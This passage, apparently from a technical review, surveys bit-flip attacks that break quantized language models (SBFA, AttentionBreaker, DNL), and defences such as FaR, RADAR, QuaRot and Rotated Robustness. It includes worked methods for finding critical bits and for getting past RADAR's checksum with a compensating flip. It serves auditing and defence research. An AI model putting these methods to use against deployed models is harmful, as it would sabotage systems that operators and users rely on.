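On each test, including the high-precision values raised the count in six of the seven models. Model size does not reliably predict fragility here, since the 16-bit Qwen3-1.7B has more known critical bits than the 16-bit Qwen3-14B, which is eight times larger.

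All these counts are minimums, because a search that tests 100 candidates can find at most 100 critical bits. Liu and Chen's random trials suggest about 115 critical bits in the integer weights of Qwen2.5-7B, where SBFA found two. The two experiments used different quantization software and different definitions of failure, so missed bits may not explain the whole gap. Guo and colleagues' own counts also vary. With high-precision values included, one of their tables lists 4 critical bits on MMLU for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and another lists 39, but the labels are inconsistent, so the tables may describe different versions of the model.

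In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the critical bits lay in a single weight matrix near the start of the model. In a follow-up experiment, Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix, searched again, and found 18 critical bits elsewhere, most of them in the corresponding matrix one layer earlier. An auditor who protects the most vulnerable component therefore has to repeat the search, because its weights may have filled the short list and kept other critical weights off it.

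Which flips count as critical also depends on the test questions. Guo and colleagues used MMLU to find flips in the 16-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then tested the same flips on other tasks. Accuracy fell to zero on SST-2 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On ARC-Easy it fell only to 32 and 41 percent, which is above chance, so a search that used ARC-Easy would not have counted these flips as critical.

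### AttentionBreaker: removing flips from a set that works

In *AttentionBreaker*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) instead first find a large set of flips that breaks the model, then remove as many as they can while keeping it broken.

They score each weight by a weighted average of the size of its gradient and the size of the weight itself, after rescaling both to a common range. To find the most fragile layers, they flip the most significant bit of the top-scoring weights in each layer and measure the loss. In those layers, they gradually increase the share of flipped weights until the loss passes a threshold, then keep the smallest set that raises the loss that far. For an 8-bit Llama-3-8B, this set contained 5,872 weights in one layer.

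An evolutionary search then shrinks the set. The program makes many copies, removes some weights at random from each, and rates every copy by

fitness = loss ÷ number of flips

A copy whose loss is below the threshold gets a negative rating. The best copy passes unchanged into the next round, while the others recombine and lose more weights. On Llama-3-8B, the search reduced 5,872 flips to three. Those three flips lowered MMLU accuracy from 67.3 percent to 0 and raised perplexity from 12.6 to 472,000.

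This search can only discard weights from the starting set, so it misses any critical bit in another layer or just below the first cutoff. It also tests only the most significant bit of each weight. That makes sense for integers, where flipping that bit causes the largest change, but flipping lower bits on a very sensitive channel can also be dangerous.

Finding three flips is also not evidence that one would have been too few. Das and colleagues used a loss threshold of 8 to choose the starting set. A single flip that reached this threshold would have a fitness of at least 8, and three flips would need a combined loss of 24 to match it. The search would therefore have favoured a single critical bit if it had tested one by itself, but it removed bits at random from a set of thousands, so it may never have done so. Guo and colleagues later broke a closely related Llama model with one flip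 in its integer weights.

### Searching without data

All the searches described so far use text or other examples. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, choose which bits to flip using only the stored weights. Their method, DNL, flips the signs of the largest weights in the early layers.

They work with floating-point weights, where a sign flip turns w into −w and so changes it by 2|w|. After training, the gradient is close to zero and the curvature term dominates, which gives

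change in loss ≈ ½ × h × (2w)² = 2hw²

If the curvature is similar throughout a layer, corrupting the largest weights does the most damage. Galil and colleagues favour early layers because an error there passes through all the later ones. A second version, 1P-DNL, runs one random input through the model to estimate the gradient and curvature, then combines these estimates with each weight's size.

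Two DNL flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 50 mathematics problems from 78 percent to 0. This model divides many of its weights among "experts" and sends each token through only a few of them, but damaging two experts was enough. Galil and colleagues found these flips by searching the first five blocks. When they searched all layers, they needed seven flips. Searching all layers worked better on Qwen3-4B, where 14 flips reduced accuracy to zero, while 30 flips in the first five blocks lowered it by only 2.3 percent of the original score. An auditor using this method should therefore search both the first five blocks and all layers.

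The choice of weights matters, since Qwen3-4B still scored 80 percent, down from 86, after 100 random sign flips in its first five blocks. But the reasoning behind DNL fails for eight-bit integers, because a sign flip moves every code by 128 steps and the largest weights no longer change the most. There is little reason to start with a large weight unless it is a super weight.

### The methods compared on the same models

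Wang and colleagues ran five of these methods on three models, took the 64 highest-ranked bits from each, and flipped each bit individually in a clean model. They stored the attacked weight matrix as 8-bit integers and the rest of the model in 16-bit form. They gave the methods that need text 16 short passages from WikiText-2 and measured perplexity on 128 others. The table shows how many of the 64 bits raised perplexity to at least 100 and to at least 1,000.

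| Method | Llama-2-7B, 100+ | Llama-2-7B, 1,000+ | Gemma-2-2B, 100+ | Gemma-2-2B, 1,000+ | Mistral-7B, 100+ | Mistral-7B, 1,000+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1P-DNL | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| GDF | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |
| Progressive Bit Search | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 37 | 6 |

AttentionBreaker was by far the most productive method on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. On Gemma-2-2B, AttentionBreaker and three of the other four methods found no critical weights. The remaining method, Progressive Bit Search, found four, three of which raised perplexity above 1,000 and cut MMLU accuracy by at least half. An auditor who had used only the other four methods would have reported that Gemma-2-2B had no single point of failure among 256 carefully chosen candidates.

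The ranking reverses for Llama-2-7B, where only two of the bits from Progressive Bit Search were critical, while AttentionBreaker had identified at least 64. A likely reason is that AttentionBreaker takes all its candidates from one layer, so nearly all of them work if that layer has many dangerous weights, but none work if it picks a bad layer. Progressive Bit Search compares all the layers at every step, so one bad choice does less harm. Wang and colleagues do not report which layers the bits came from, so this explanation is a guess.

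DNL did poorly on all three models, as two's complement arithmetic would suggest. GDF's low counts are more surprising, since failures are linked to sensitive channels. But most flips on a sensitive channel are harmless, even in the sign bit, so a method can select the right kind of channel and still pick the wrong weights. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in activation outliers partly explain why Gemma-2-2B is harder to break, but they leave testing this to later work.

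The comparison leaves out SBFA, so there is no direct evidence of whether SBFA would have found more bits on these models. It also tests Progressive Bit Search on a task it was not designed for, because many of its 64 flips may be harmful only in combination. Each method's success also depends on its settings. For example, the two DNL variants searched only the first five blocks, although Galil and colleagues had found that Qwen3-4B was easier to break when they searched all of them.

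Wang and colleagues then flipped the same bits in vision-language models (which accept images as well as text) that other developers had built from these three language models. In Llama-2-7B, only one of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits had halved accuracy on MMLU. In each of the three models built from it, all 64 halved accuracy on questions about images. Much of the difference may be because the image questions were open-ended, while the MMLU questions were multiple-choice. Still, a list of bits from a public model is an easy source of candidates for any model built on it, and an auditor should include the bits that seemed less harmful in the original.

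Some flips change a model's behaviour without crossing the usual thresholds. At least 14 of the bit flips that Progressive Bit Search chose on Llama-2-7B made the model give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the MMLU questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 10 percent. Llama-2-7B answers only 47 percent of these questions correctly before any flips, so it has less accuracy to lose. Counting how often each answer appears would reveal this damage using the answers already collected.

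### When a search finds nothing

If a guided search finds no critical bits, the auditor cannot estimate how many remain, because the scoring rule selects which bits to test and may rank the critical ones too low. Running several methods with different rules helps, as it did for Gemma-2-2B, but gives no upper limit on the number remaining.

Random injection can give one. If a model has c bits that each break it whenever they flip, the probability that it survives N trials at flip probability p is about

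e^(−N × c × p)

With 1,000 trials and a probability of 0.0003, the chance of seeing no failure falls to 5 percent when c is 10. An auditor who sees no failure in 1,000 trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the model has fewer than about ten critical bits. Ruling out even one critical bit with the same confidence takes about 10,000 trials without a failure, or roughly a day of computing at 8 seconds per trial.

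This limit assumes that a critical bit still breaks the model when thousands or millions of other bits have flipped, which nobody has tested systematically. It also applies only to the chosen storage format, writable domain and definition of failure. Only testing every bit could prove that a model has no critical bits, and an attacker needs to find just one that the auditor missed.

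## How defences spread or shield the sensitivity

Flipping one bit in an eight-bit weight shifts an output by at most 128 quantization steps times the activation that the weight multiplies. A defence that keeps the eight-bit format can reduce the activation that any single weight multiplies, as FaR, QuaRot and Rotated Robustness do. RADAR instead looks for changed weights and erases them, without altering the activations.

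### Rewiring single connections

*Forget and Rewire* (Nazari, Makrani and colleagues, 2024) calls a neuron dead if its activation stays near zero on a batch of sample inputs. The weights on a dead neuron's channel contribute almost nothing to the next layer's output, so the paper's defence, FaR, uses them to store copies of important weights.

The program computes a gradient for every weight and picks the most important one. It then finds a dead channel in the same layer, overwrites that channel's weight with a copy of the important weight, and sends half of the important activation to each copy. Suppose a layer computes

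y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃

where w₁ is the important weight and x₂ is close to zero. After rewiring, it computes

y = (x₁/2)w₁ + (x₁/2)w₁ + x₃w₃

If x₁ is 6 and the step is 0.005, flipping the sign bit of w₁ would have shifted the output by 3.84 before the split. Each copy now multiplies an activation of 3, so the same flip shifts the output by 1.92. A weight's gradient is proportional to its activation, so it also halves, and an attacker who searches by gradient is less likely to choose either copy. The program recomputes the gradients after each rewiring and moves on to the next weight. The division factor sets how many ways the program splits the activation.

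The layer's output is nearly unchanged when the dead channel's value x₂ is close to zero, but on other inputs it loses the term x₂w₂. Nazari and colleagues measured accuracy losses of up to 1.97 percent on image and text classifiers. In their strongest test, they rewired 15 percent of the parameters in each layer with a division factor of 5. An attacker who knew the complete rewiring plan then needed 1.68 times as many flips to lower accuracy by 10 percent. Attackers who knew less needed up to about four times as many.

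FaR protects only the individual connections it selects, so every other weight still multiplies the full activation. Channel 706 of OPT-125M multiplies 3,072 weights in one layer, and protecting all of them would take thousands of separate rewirings. This limitation matters when comparing FaR with other defences because Liu and Chen limited its overhead by setting the rewiring ratio to 0.05 percent, 300 times lower than the 15 percent in the original test.

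### Checking groups of weights

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed their defence for image classifiers under attack by about ten well-chosen flips. The software divides each layer's weights into groups, putting neighbours in memory into different groups. A secret 16-bit key determines which integer codes it negates before adding up the group. From the sum M it computes a two-bit signature:

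first bit = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2, second bit = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. The correct signatures stay in memory on the processor chip, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker cannot reach. Whenever the processor loads a group of weights, the software recomputes the signature and sets the whole group to zero if it doesn't match the stored one.

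A group with a sum of 1,000 has the signature (1, 1). If an attacker flips the sign bit of a code of 5 in it, the code becomes −123, the sum drops to 872 and the signature changes to (1, 0). A white-box attacker can get past RADAR with a compensating flip, a second sign flip that raises the sum by 128 and restores the signature.

Flips in lower bits often go undetected without any compensation. Flipping bit 4 of the same code raises the sum to 1,016, and the signature stays at (1, 1). A change of 16 crosses a multiple of 128 only about one time in eight. Such a flip can still be dangerous on an outlier channel. Li and colleagues suggest a third signature bit to catch flips in bit 6, but that would miss many flips in lower bits.

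Erasing a whole group does limited damage because most of its weights are already close to zero. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, ten targeted bit flips cut accuracy from 69.8 to 0.2 percent. Zeroing the flagged groups, each with 512 weights, restored it to 60.7 percent.

A language model with a super weight might not recover so well, since zeroing that weight alone can ruin it. If a RADAR group contained a super weight, a sign flip in any of the other 511 weights would make the defence zero the super weight too. Flipping any one of hundreds of otherwise harmless bits could then ruin the model. This is an inference from separate findings, but a tester could check it with a single flip.

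### Rotating the activations

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) designed *QuaRot* to run language models with four-bit weights and activations, not to stop an attacker. Outlier channels made four-bit rounding difficult because one large value forces coarse rounding on all the values that share its step, so they mixed the channels before rounding.

Write a layer's activations as a row X and its weights as a matrix W, so that the output is XW. A matrix Q is orthogonal if QQᵀ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Inserting QQᵀ between the activations and the weights therefore leaves the output as it was:

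XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The operator stores QᵀW instead of W, and the model multiplies it by XQ instead of X.

The building block is the two-channel rotation from the normalization example, which turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). To see what repeated mixing does to an outlier, take four channels with the activations (8, 0, 0, 0). Mixing the first channel with the second and the third with the fourth gives

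(5.66, 5.66, 0, 0)

Mixing the first with the third and the second with the fourth then gives

(4, 4, 4, 4)

The weights go through the same two steps. If one output has the weights (0.5, 0.1, −0.3, 0.1), its rotated weights are (0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.4). The original layer outputs 8 × 0.5 = 4, and the rotated layer also outputs 4 × (0.2 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 4.

If a sign flip changes one stored weight by 0.64, the original layer's output shifts by 5.12 when that weight is the first one and doesn't change when it is any other. The rotated layer's output shifts by 2.56 whichever weight is flipped.

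The average squared shift is about 6.55 in both layers. The averages always match because an orthogonal matrix preserves the sum of the squared activations. If the weight errors stay the same size, rotation doesn't reduce the mean squared error from a flip in a random place. It makes the errors more equal, which helps because catastrophic failures come from the few very large ones.

Ashkboos and colleagues use a Hadamard matrix, which continues this pairing until every channel is spread evenly over all coordinates (positions in the mixed list). Pairing alone works only for widths that are powers of two, so for other widths they combine it with a known Hadamard matrix of a suitable size. For a width of 768, which is 64 × 12, they can use one of size 12. They also flip the signs of some coordinates at random.

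Most of the rotation adds no computation at run time because it is built into neighbouring weight matrices in advance. Only one and a half Hadamard transforms per block remain to be computed while the model runs. The normalization weights are first multiplied into the linear layers that follow, so that no channel-by-channel scaling stands between the rotation and its inverse. An implementation that then deletes the old normalization weights would also remove some of CoarseHammer's targets. Rotated Robustness wouldn't have this benefit, because it leaves the normalization weights in place.

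### How far mixing spreads one channel

Each level of mixing turns a single value v into two values of size v/√2. After d levels, the contribution of one channel occupies 2ᵈ coordinates, and its peak has shrunk by a factor of 2^(d/2). For a channel that starts at 8:

| Mixing depth d | Coordinates reached | Size in each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 |
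| 9 | 512 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.125 |

The rule describes the contribution of a single channel. In a real layer all channels are active at once, so each coordinate receives the sum of many contributions, which may cancel or add up. For example, the four-channel rotation turns (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0), creating an outlier that the input did not have. Liu and Chen therefore do not claim that rotation lowers the peak of every activation vector.

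Such an alignment would be unusual across thousands of channels. Ashkboos and colleagues plotted the activations entering part of the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B and found that the outliers disappeared after rotation. An evaluator can measure the real peaks by running calibration text through the rotated model and recording the largest value in each coordinate, just as channel sensitivity gives the peaks for the original model.

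The equation XW = (XQ)(QᵀW) is exact only before rounding. The operator rounds QᵀW to integer codes, and rotated weights generally fall between two codes. If the last weight in the example were 0.105 instead of 0.1, the first rotated weight would be 0.2025. At a step of 0.005 that is 40.5 steps, so the software has to store either 40 or 41. The step can change too, since rotation changes the largest weight for each output.

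The deployed model is therefore a slightly different approximation of the same full-precision model. The difference is small at eight bits, and Ashkboos and colleagues report no loss of quality for Llama-2 models at eight or six bits. An evaluator should still measure the rotated model's clean perplexity, because damage from rounding could otherwise be mistaken for damage from bit flips, or the reverse.

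### Mixing the sensitive channels more deeply

A full Hadamard rotation mixes every channel to the maximum depth, including thousands that pose little danger. Liu and Chen's Rotated Robustness (RoR) concentrates the mixing on the sensitive channels.

Its planning program first measures the sensitivity of each channel on calibration text. For each layer it then sets an upper and a lower threshold, based on the mean and spread of the sensitivities. Channels above the upper threshold get the full depth, and those below the lower threshold get a small minimum depth. In between, a channel with sensitivity m gets

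depth = k + ⌈(L − k) × ln(m/τ₁) / ln(τ₂/τ₁)⌉

where k is the minimum depth, L is the full depth, τ₁ and τ₂ are the lower and upper thresholds, and the brackets mean rounding up.

In the OPT-125M layer that contains channel 706, the upper threshold is about 5.46. Liu and Chen set the lower threshold to 15 percent of that, or 0.82. They use 30 percent for models with at least a billion parameters. Channel 706 has a sensitivity of 7.81, so it gets the full depth of 9, which reduces its peak to 0.35. With a minimum depth of 1, a channel with a sensitivity of 2 would get a depth of 1 + ⌈8 × 0.47⌉ = 5, which would also reduce its peak to about 0.35.

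The program can't give every channel its exact target depth, because each mixing step acts on a whole group. It therefore sorts the channels by sensitivity, which puts those with similar target depths next to each other. For example, eight sorted channels might have target depths of 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The program mixes channel 1 with channel 2, then mixes that pair with channels 3 and 4, and finally mixes the first four channels with the last four. This spreads channel 1 across all eight coordinates, channel 3 across four and channel 5 across two. If channel 4 alone had a target depth of 3, channel 3 would be its partner and receive the same depth.

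The last step flips the signs of some coordinates according to a fixed random list. This doesn't change any magnitudes, so it doesn't add to the spreading. The program then applies the reverse transform to the weights, rounds them and stores them. While the model runs, the software reorders, mixes and sign-flips the activations before each protected layer.

The mixing needs a width that is a power of two because it repeatedly joins groups of equal size. Liu and Chen divide other widths into segments and mix each one separately. A layer with 768 channels is split into segments of 512 and 256, and one with 3,584 into segments of 2,048, 1,024 and 512. Each segment takes consecutive channels from the sorted list, and the most sensitive channels go into the largest segment.

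RoR spreads a fully mixed channel only across the coordinates in its own segment. In the 768-channel layer, it divides the peak of the most sensitive channel by √512, or 22.6, while a full-width Hadamard rotation divides it by √768, or 27.7. With 3,584 channels, the factors are 45.3 and 59.9. The segment size also caps how many weights an attacker must change to recreate an old failure.

Even a full-depth channel can remain fairly large. The Qwen2.5-7B channel with a sensitivity of 141 still contributes up to 3.1 to each of its 2,048 coordinates, about half the activation of 6 in the earlier flip examples. The critical channel in Llama-2-7B, by contrast, drops from 9.44 to 0.15 because its layer is 4,096 channels wide and needs no division.

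### Random flips on the defended models

Liu and Chen compared the four defences under random flips on four models. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of defence and model at the same flip probability as before, 0.0003 per weight bit, which came to between 859,000 and 15.7 million flips per trial, depending on the model. The table gives the worst perplexity in any trial, followed by the number of trials in which perplexity passed 100.

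| Defence | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 226 / 2 | 153 / 1 | 934 / 1 | 32,500 / 34 |
| FaR | 30.41 / 0 | 20.38 / 0 | 9.24 / 0 | 11.38 / 0 |
| RADAR | 70.5 million / 1,000 | 2.45 million / 1,000 | 105,000 / 1,000 | 299,000 / 1,000 |
| QuaRot's Hadamard rotation | 15.49 / 0 | 12.21 / 0 | 6.35 / 0 | 8.39 / 0 |
| RoR | 15.52 / 0 | 12.23 / 0 | 6.36 / 0 | 8.43 / 0 |

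Only Qwen2.5-7B failed often enough without a defence for its failure counts to say much about whether the defences work. If a model fails once in 1,000 trials, a defence that only moved the critical bits elsewhere would still have about a 37 percent chance of showing no failures in another 1,000. The worst perplexities are more informative. On Llama-2-7B, the worst perplexity fell from 934 to about 6.4 with either rotation, close to the clean score of 5.18.

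The defended models may also still have single points of failure. By the calculation for random searches, zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with up to about ten critical bits in each model. Even ten would be a large improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, whose undefended failure rate suggested about 115.

RoR and the Hadamard rotation performed almost identically, so this test gives no reason to prefer ranked mixing over uniform mixing. FaR also had no failures, which is more surprising because it rewired only about one weight in 2,000. It chose those weights by gradient, which may have covered most of the critical ones. Its worst perplexities were higher than those of the rotations on all four models, which is consistent with FaR leaving most connections exposed.

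Models defended by RADAR failed in every trial, far more often than undefended models, because the faults were so dense. At this flip rate, about 13 percent of groups of 512 weights contain an odd number of flipped sign bits, and flips in lower bits trigger further alarms. RADAR therefore erased a substantial share of every layer, most of which would have worked well enough with the flips left in place. Li and colleagues had designed it for a handful of targeted flips and considered random flips too weak to count as an attack. The result is a good reason not to use RADAR in memory with many random errors, but it doesn't measure how well RADAR handles ten targeted flips.

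### What ranking the channels adds

Liu and Chen's comparison of mixing sensitive channels with mixing random ones is evidence that sensitive channels cause failures, and it also shows how much the ranking matters. The random version differed from RoR only in the order of the channels, so an outlier channel could get very little mixing while a harmless channel was mixed to the full depth.

The ranked version did better on all four models at each of three settings of the lower threshold. After 100 gradient-guided flips on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model from Hugging Face, perplexity reached 33 with ranking and about 9 × 10¹⁸ with a random order. Perplexity before the flips was nearly the same in both versions, so a worse starting model does not explain the gap.

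This is strong evidence that a limited amount of mixing should go to the sensitive channels. It is weaker evidence of RoR's advantage over QuaRot, which mixes all channels fully and so doesn't need to rank them. Against gradient-guided attacks, RoR did better than the Hadamard rotation on some small models and about as well on the others. The clearer benefit of ranking is speed, because partial mixing takes less computation.

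### Storage and speed

RoR's lists take six bytes for each input channel of a protected layer, four for the position and one each for the depth and the sign. The mixing adds little arithmetic, about 0.56 percent even at full depth in a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs. But the software also has to move the activations around in memory, so the real delay is longer.

Liu and Chen measured the overhead on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics processor, with eight texts at a time. They separately timed prefill, in which the model reads each text's whole 2,048-token prompt, and decode, in which it generates one new token for each text. The table shows the lowest and highest overheads across OPT-125M, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with about 12 billion parameters.

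| Defence | Extra storage | Extra prefill time | Extra decode time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaR | 1.40% | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% |
| RADAR | 0.05% | 2.2% to 4.9% | −1.4% to 131% |
| QuaRot's Hadamard rotation | 0.02% to 0.10% | 14% to 68% | 4.1% to 15% |
| RoR | 0.10% to 0.58% | 5.2% to 14% | 0.5% to 9.8% |

RoR had a lower prefill overhead than the Hadamard rotation on every model. In decode it was faster on three models and equal on the Mistral model. RoR needs six times as much extra storage as the rotation, but that is still less than 1 percent.

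The figures for the other three defences come from versions that Liu and Chen wrote or adapted while proposing a competing method. They explain their choices, but those choices affect the results. Their Hadamard version takes one sixth of RoR's extra storage on each model, which is the amount needed to store a separate list of signs for every protected layer. This suggests that it rotates the activations again before each layer, whereas the original QuaRot builds much of the rotation into the weights. If so, the 68 percent delay on OPT-125M is probably longer than the original design would cause.

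The gap is widest for FaR. Nazari and colleagues measured at most 2.5 percent extra inference time in their main tests, and 4 to 6 percent on a small embedded device. Their largest model had 334 million parameters, and they warned that models with billions would need an optimized software library. Liu and Chen wrote a version for graphics processors, but a faster one may be possible. The original FaR also took up to 9.3 percent more storage, because it rewired far more connections.

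For RADAR, Li and colleagues simulated an Arm processor running image classifiers and found delays of 1.8 to 5.3 percent with interleaved groups. Liu and Chen's low prefill figures are in the same range. The checks slow decode more because the software has to check all the weights again for each token it adds to a text, while in prefill a single check covers thousands of tokens. Liu and Chen's timings leave out recovery, so an attack that keeps triggering the alarm would slow the model further.

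## Computing the reconstruction cost when the defence is known

An attacker who knows the defence can work out which changes to the defended model would have the same effect as a bit flip that destroyed the undefended one. The reconstruction cost is the number of stored bits that must change. Liu and Chen calculated it for the three single points of failure they had verified. In OPT-125M, the flipped bit is in the weight that connects channel 706 to output 643 of its layer. In Llama-2-7B, the weight connects channel 1,512 to output 1,100, and in Qwen2.5-7B it connects channel 1,923 to output 17,094.

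### The procedure

The calculation has five steps.

1. Flip the bit in the undefended model, confirm that the model fails, and record the change in the weight, δ. For a sign bit, δ is 128 quantization steps, downwards if the bit was 0 and upwards if it was 1.
2. Use the defence's settings to find a change to the defended weights that shifts the layer's output by the same amount on every input.
3. Divide each required change by the defended model's quantization step, round to a whole number, and add the result to the stored code. If the sum falls outside the range of the codes, use the nearest code inside it.
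4. Compare the old and new codes bit by bit. The number of differing bits is the reconstruction cost, and the number of codes with at least one differing bit is the number of touched weights.
5. Load the new codes and measure perplexity again.

For step 4, software computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two codes, which has a 1 wherever they differ, and counts the 1s. The XOR of 5 (00000101) and 8 (00001000) is 00001101, so changing 5 to 8 takes three bit flips in one weight.

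Step 3 has to use the quantization step size of the clean defended model. Recalculating the step size from the altered weights would change a scale factor, which this attacker is not allowed to do.

The replay in step 5 catches mistakes that don't show up in the count. The first version of Liu and Chen's paper gives the position of the Llama-2-7B weight as [1512, 1100], with the input channel first, while the revision gives [1100, 1512], with the output channel first. The layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so both positions exist. A program that read the numbers in the wrong order would reconstruct a flip in an unrelated weight and probably still report thousands of changed bits, but the model might keep working.

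### Why FaR costs a few bits

FaR replaces one important connection with k copies of its weight, each of which multiplies 1/k of the activation x. All the copies feed the same output, so they share a quantization step and have the same code. An attacker who flips the same bit in every copy changes each one by δ, and the output shifts by

k × (x/k) × δ = xδ

Flipping these k bits reproduces the original error exactly. In Liu and Chen's tests, this took six bit flips on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but on OPT-125M the original single flip was enough, probably because FaR had not rewired that connection. FaR rewired only about one weight in 2,000 in these tests.

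More copies would force the attacker to flip more bits, but each extra copy overwrites another weight and adds only one bit to the attack. Nazari and colleagues never expected the number of flips to rise into the thousands. Their diagram of the design shows two three-flip attacks growing to six and seven flips.

### Why RADAR costs two bits

RADAR leaves the weights as they are, so the attacker can repeat the original flip and hide it from the checksum with a compensating sign flip in the same group.

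The compensating flip has to reverse the original flip's change to the group's sum. Two flips that each lower the sum by 128 lower it by 256 together, which restores the second signature bit but changes the first. Because RADAR's secret key negates some of the codes, the attacker needs the key to know which way a flip will move the sum. With the key, the attacker can use roughly half of the other 511 weights in the group to compensate. The compensating flip can be harmless to the model, since most sign flips do no harm on their own.

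Li and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who knows that the software uses a checksum but doesn't know the key or which weights share a group. They tested this attack on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, by adding ten compensating flips to ten harmful ones. Detection fell sharply when each group consisted of neighbouring weights, but stayed close to its usual level when the groups were interleaved.

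Guessing would be even harder in a large language model. The Llama-2-7B layer with the known single point of failure has about 16.8 million weights, or 32,768 groups of 512. A randomly chosen second weight would be in the right group about once in 33,000 tries. The two-bit figure therefore applies only to an attacker who can read the key. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key, so Liu and Chen's test of RADAR gives the attacker more knowledge than usual.

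### Why rotation spreads one change down a column

Under a rotation, the model multiplies the rotated activations XQ by the stored weights QᵀW. Each row of W holds the weights on one channel, and each column holds the weights of one output. Flipping a bit of the weight in row r and column c of the undefended model adds ΔW to W, where ΔW is δ at that position and zero everywhere else. This changes the output by XΔW.

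To reproduce this, the attacker has to add some matrix E to the stored weights such that

(XQ)E = XΔW for every input X

This requires QE = ΔW. Multiplying both sides by Qᵀ, and using QᵀQ = I, gives

E = QᵀΔW

Since ΔW has only one non-zero entry, E is zero outside column c. Inside that column, its entry in row i is

δ × Q[r, i]

The attacker therefore has to change every weight in the column whose coordinate contains part of channel r. If the rotation spreads the channel evenly over n coordinates, each of these weights rises or falls by δ/√n. No other set of changes reproduces the original error on every possible input.

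In the four-channel example, the first original weight is 0.5, which has the code 100 at a step of 0.005. Flipping its sign bit changes the code to −28, so the weight changes by δ = −0.64. The rotation spreads this channel equally over four coordinates, so each stored rotated weight has to fall by 0.32, or 64 steps if the step stays the same.

| Rotated weight | Old code | New code | Bits changed |
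|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 (00101000) | −24 (11101000) | 2 |
| 0 | 0 (00000000) | −64 (11000000) | 2 |
| 0.4 | 80 (01010000) | 16 (00010000) | 1 |
| 0.4 | 80 (01010000) | 16 (00010000) | 1 |

The attacker now has to change six bits in four weights instead of one bit in one weight. Each rotated activation is 4, so the output shifts by 4 × 4 × (−0.32) = −5.12, the same shift the original flip caused.

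In Llama-2-7B the changes are much smaller and far more numerous. The critical channel reaches 9.44, and the rotation spreads it over 4,096 coordinates, with 9.44/64 in each. Each weight in the column changes by δ/64, and together they shift the output by

4,096 × (9.44/64) × (δ/64) = 9.44δ

The products add up like this only if each weight changes in the right direction. With random directions, most of the changes would cancel, and the error would typically be about 64 times smaller.

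### The measured costs

Liu and Chen applied the procedure to FaR, RADAR, QuaRot's Hadamard rotation and their own RoR.

| Model | Defence | Bits changed | Weights touched | Replay perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | None | 1 | 1 | 2,480 |
| OPT-125M | FaR | 1 | 1 | 2,840 |
| OPT-125M | RADAR | 2 | 2 | 2,470 |
| OPT-125M | Hadamard rotation | 2,714 | 767 | 1,910 |
| OPT-125M | RoR | 1,906 | 512 | 2,870 |
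| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 1 | 1 | 428,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FaR | 6 | 6 | 643,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RADAR | 2 | 2 | 429,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hadamard rotation | 12,341 | 3,583 | 536,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RoR | 6,133 | 2,048 | 204,000 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 1 | 1 | 21,800 |
| Llama-2-7B | FaR | 6 | 6 | 17,800 |
| Llama-2-7B | RADAR | 2 | 2 | 21,800 |
| Llama-2-7B | Hadamard rotation | 12,264 | 4,095 | 17,700 |
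| Llama-2-7B | RoR | 12,197 | 4,095 | 29,400 |

Every replay pushed perplexity far above the failure threshold of 100, so all twelve reconstructions on defended models succeeded. The perplexities under RADAR are within 1 percent of the undefended ones, so the compensating flips had almost no effect on perplexity.

The rotated models differ more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the loss under RoR was about 6 percent lower than without the defence (12.2 instead of 13.0). Perplexity was less than half as high, because it is the exponential of the loss. Rounding can explain some difference. If the exact change is 2.8 steps and the software rounds it to 3, every weight in the column overshoots together, and the reconstructed error is 7 percent too large. The defended model also starts from slightly different rounded weights.

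By this measure, RoR does no better than the older Hadamard rotation. The attacker needs almost the same number of bits against either defence on Llama-2-7B, but needs 1.4 times as many against the Hadamard rotation as against RoR on OPT-125M, and twice as many on Qwen2.5-7B.

Most of this difference comes from the number of weights the attacker has to touch. RoR spreads a critical channel only across its own segment, which has 512 channels in the OPT-125M layer and 2,048 in the Qwen2.5-7B layer. The attacker should therefore have to change 512 and 2,048 weights, the same numbers Liu and Chen found. The Hadamard rotation instead spreads the channel across the whole layer. On Llama-2-7B, RoR doesn't have to split the layer, so both rotations spread the critical channel equally far.

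In the other four cases, the count is one less than the full width (767, 3,583 and, for both rotations, 4,095). Liu and Chen don't explain why, but the cause is probably the limited range of the codes. An output's largest weight already has the code 127 or −127, so if the attack pushes it further out, there is no larger code to store and the weight doesn't change.

### Checking the bits per weight

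We can also check the bit counts. On Llama-2-7B, the original flip changes one weight by 128 steps. Spreading that change over 4,096 coordinates changes each weight by 128/√4,096 = 2 steps.

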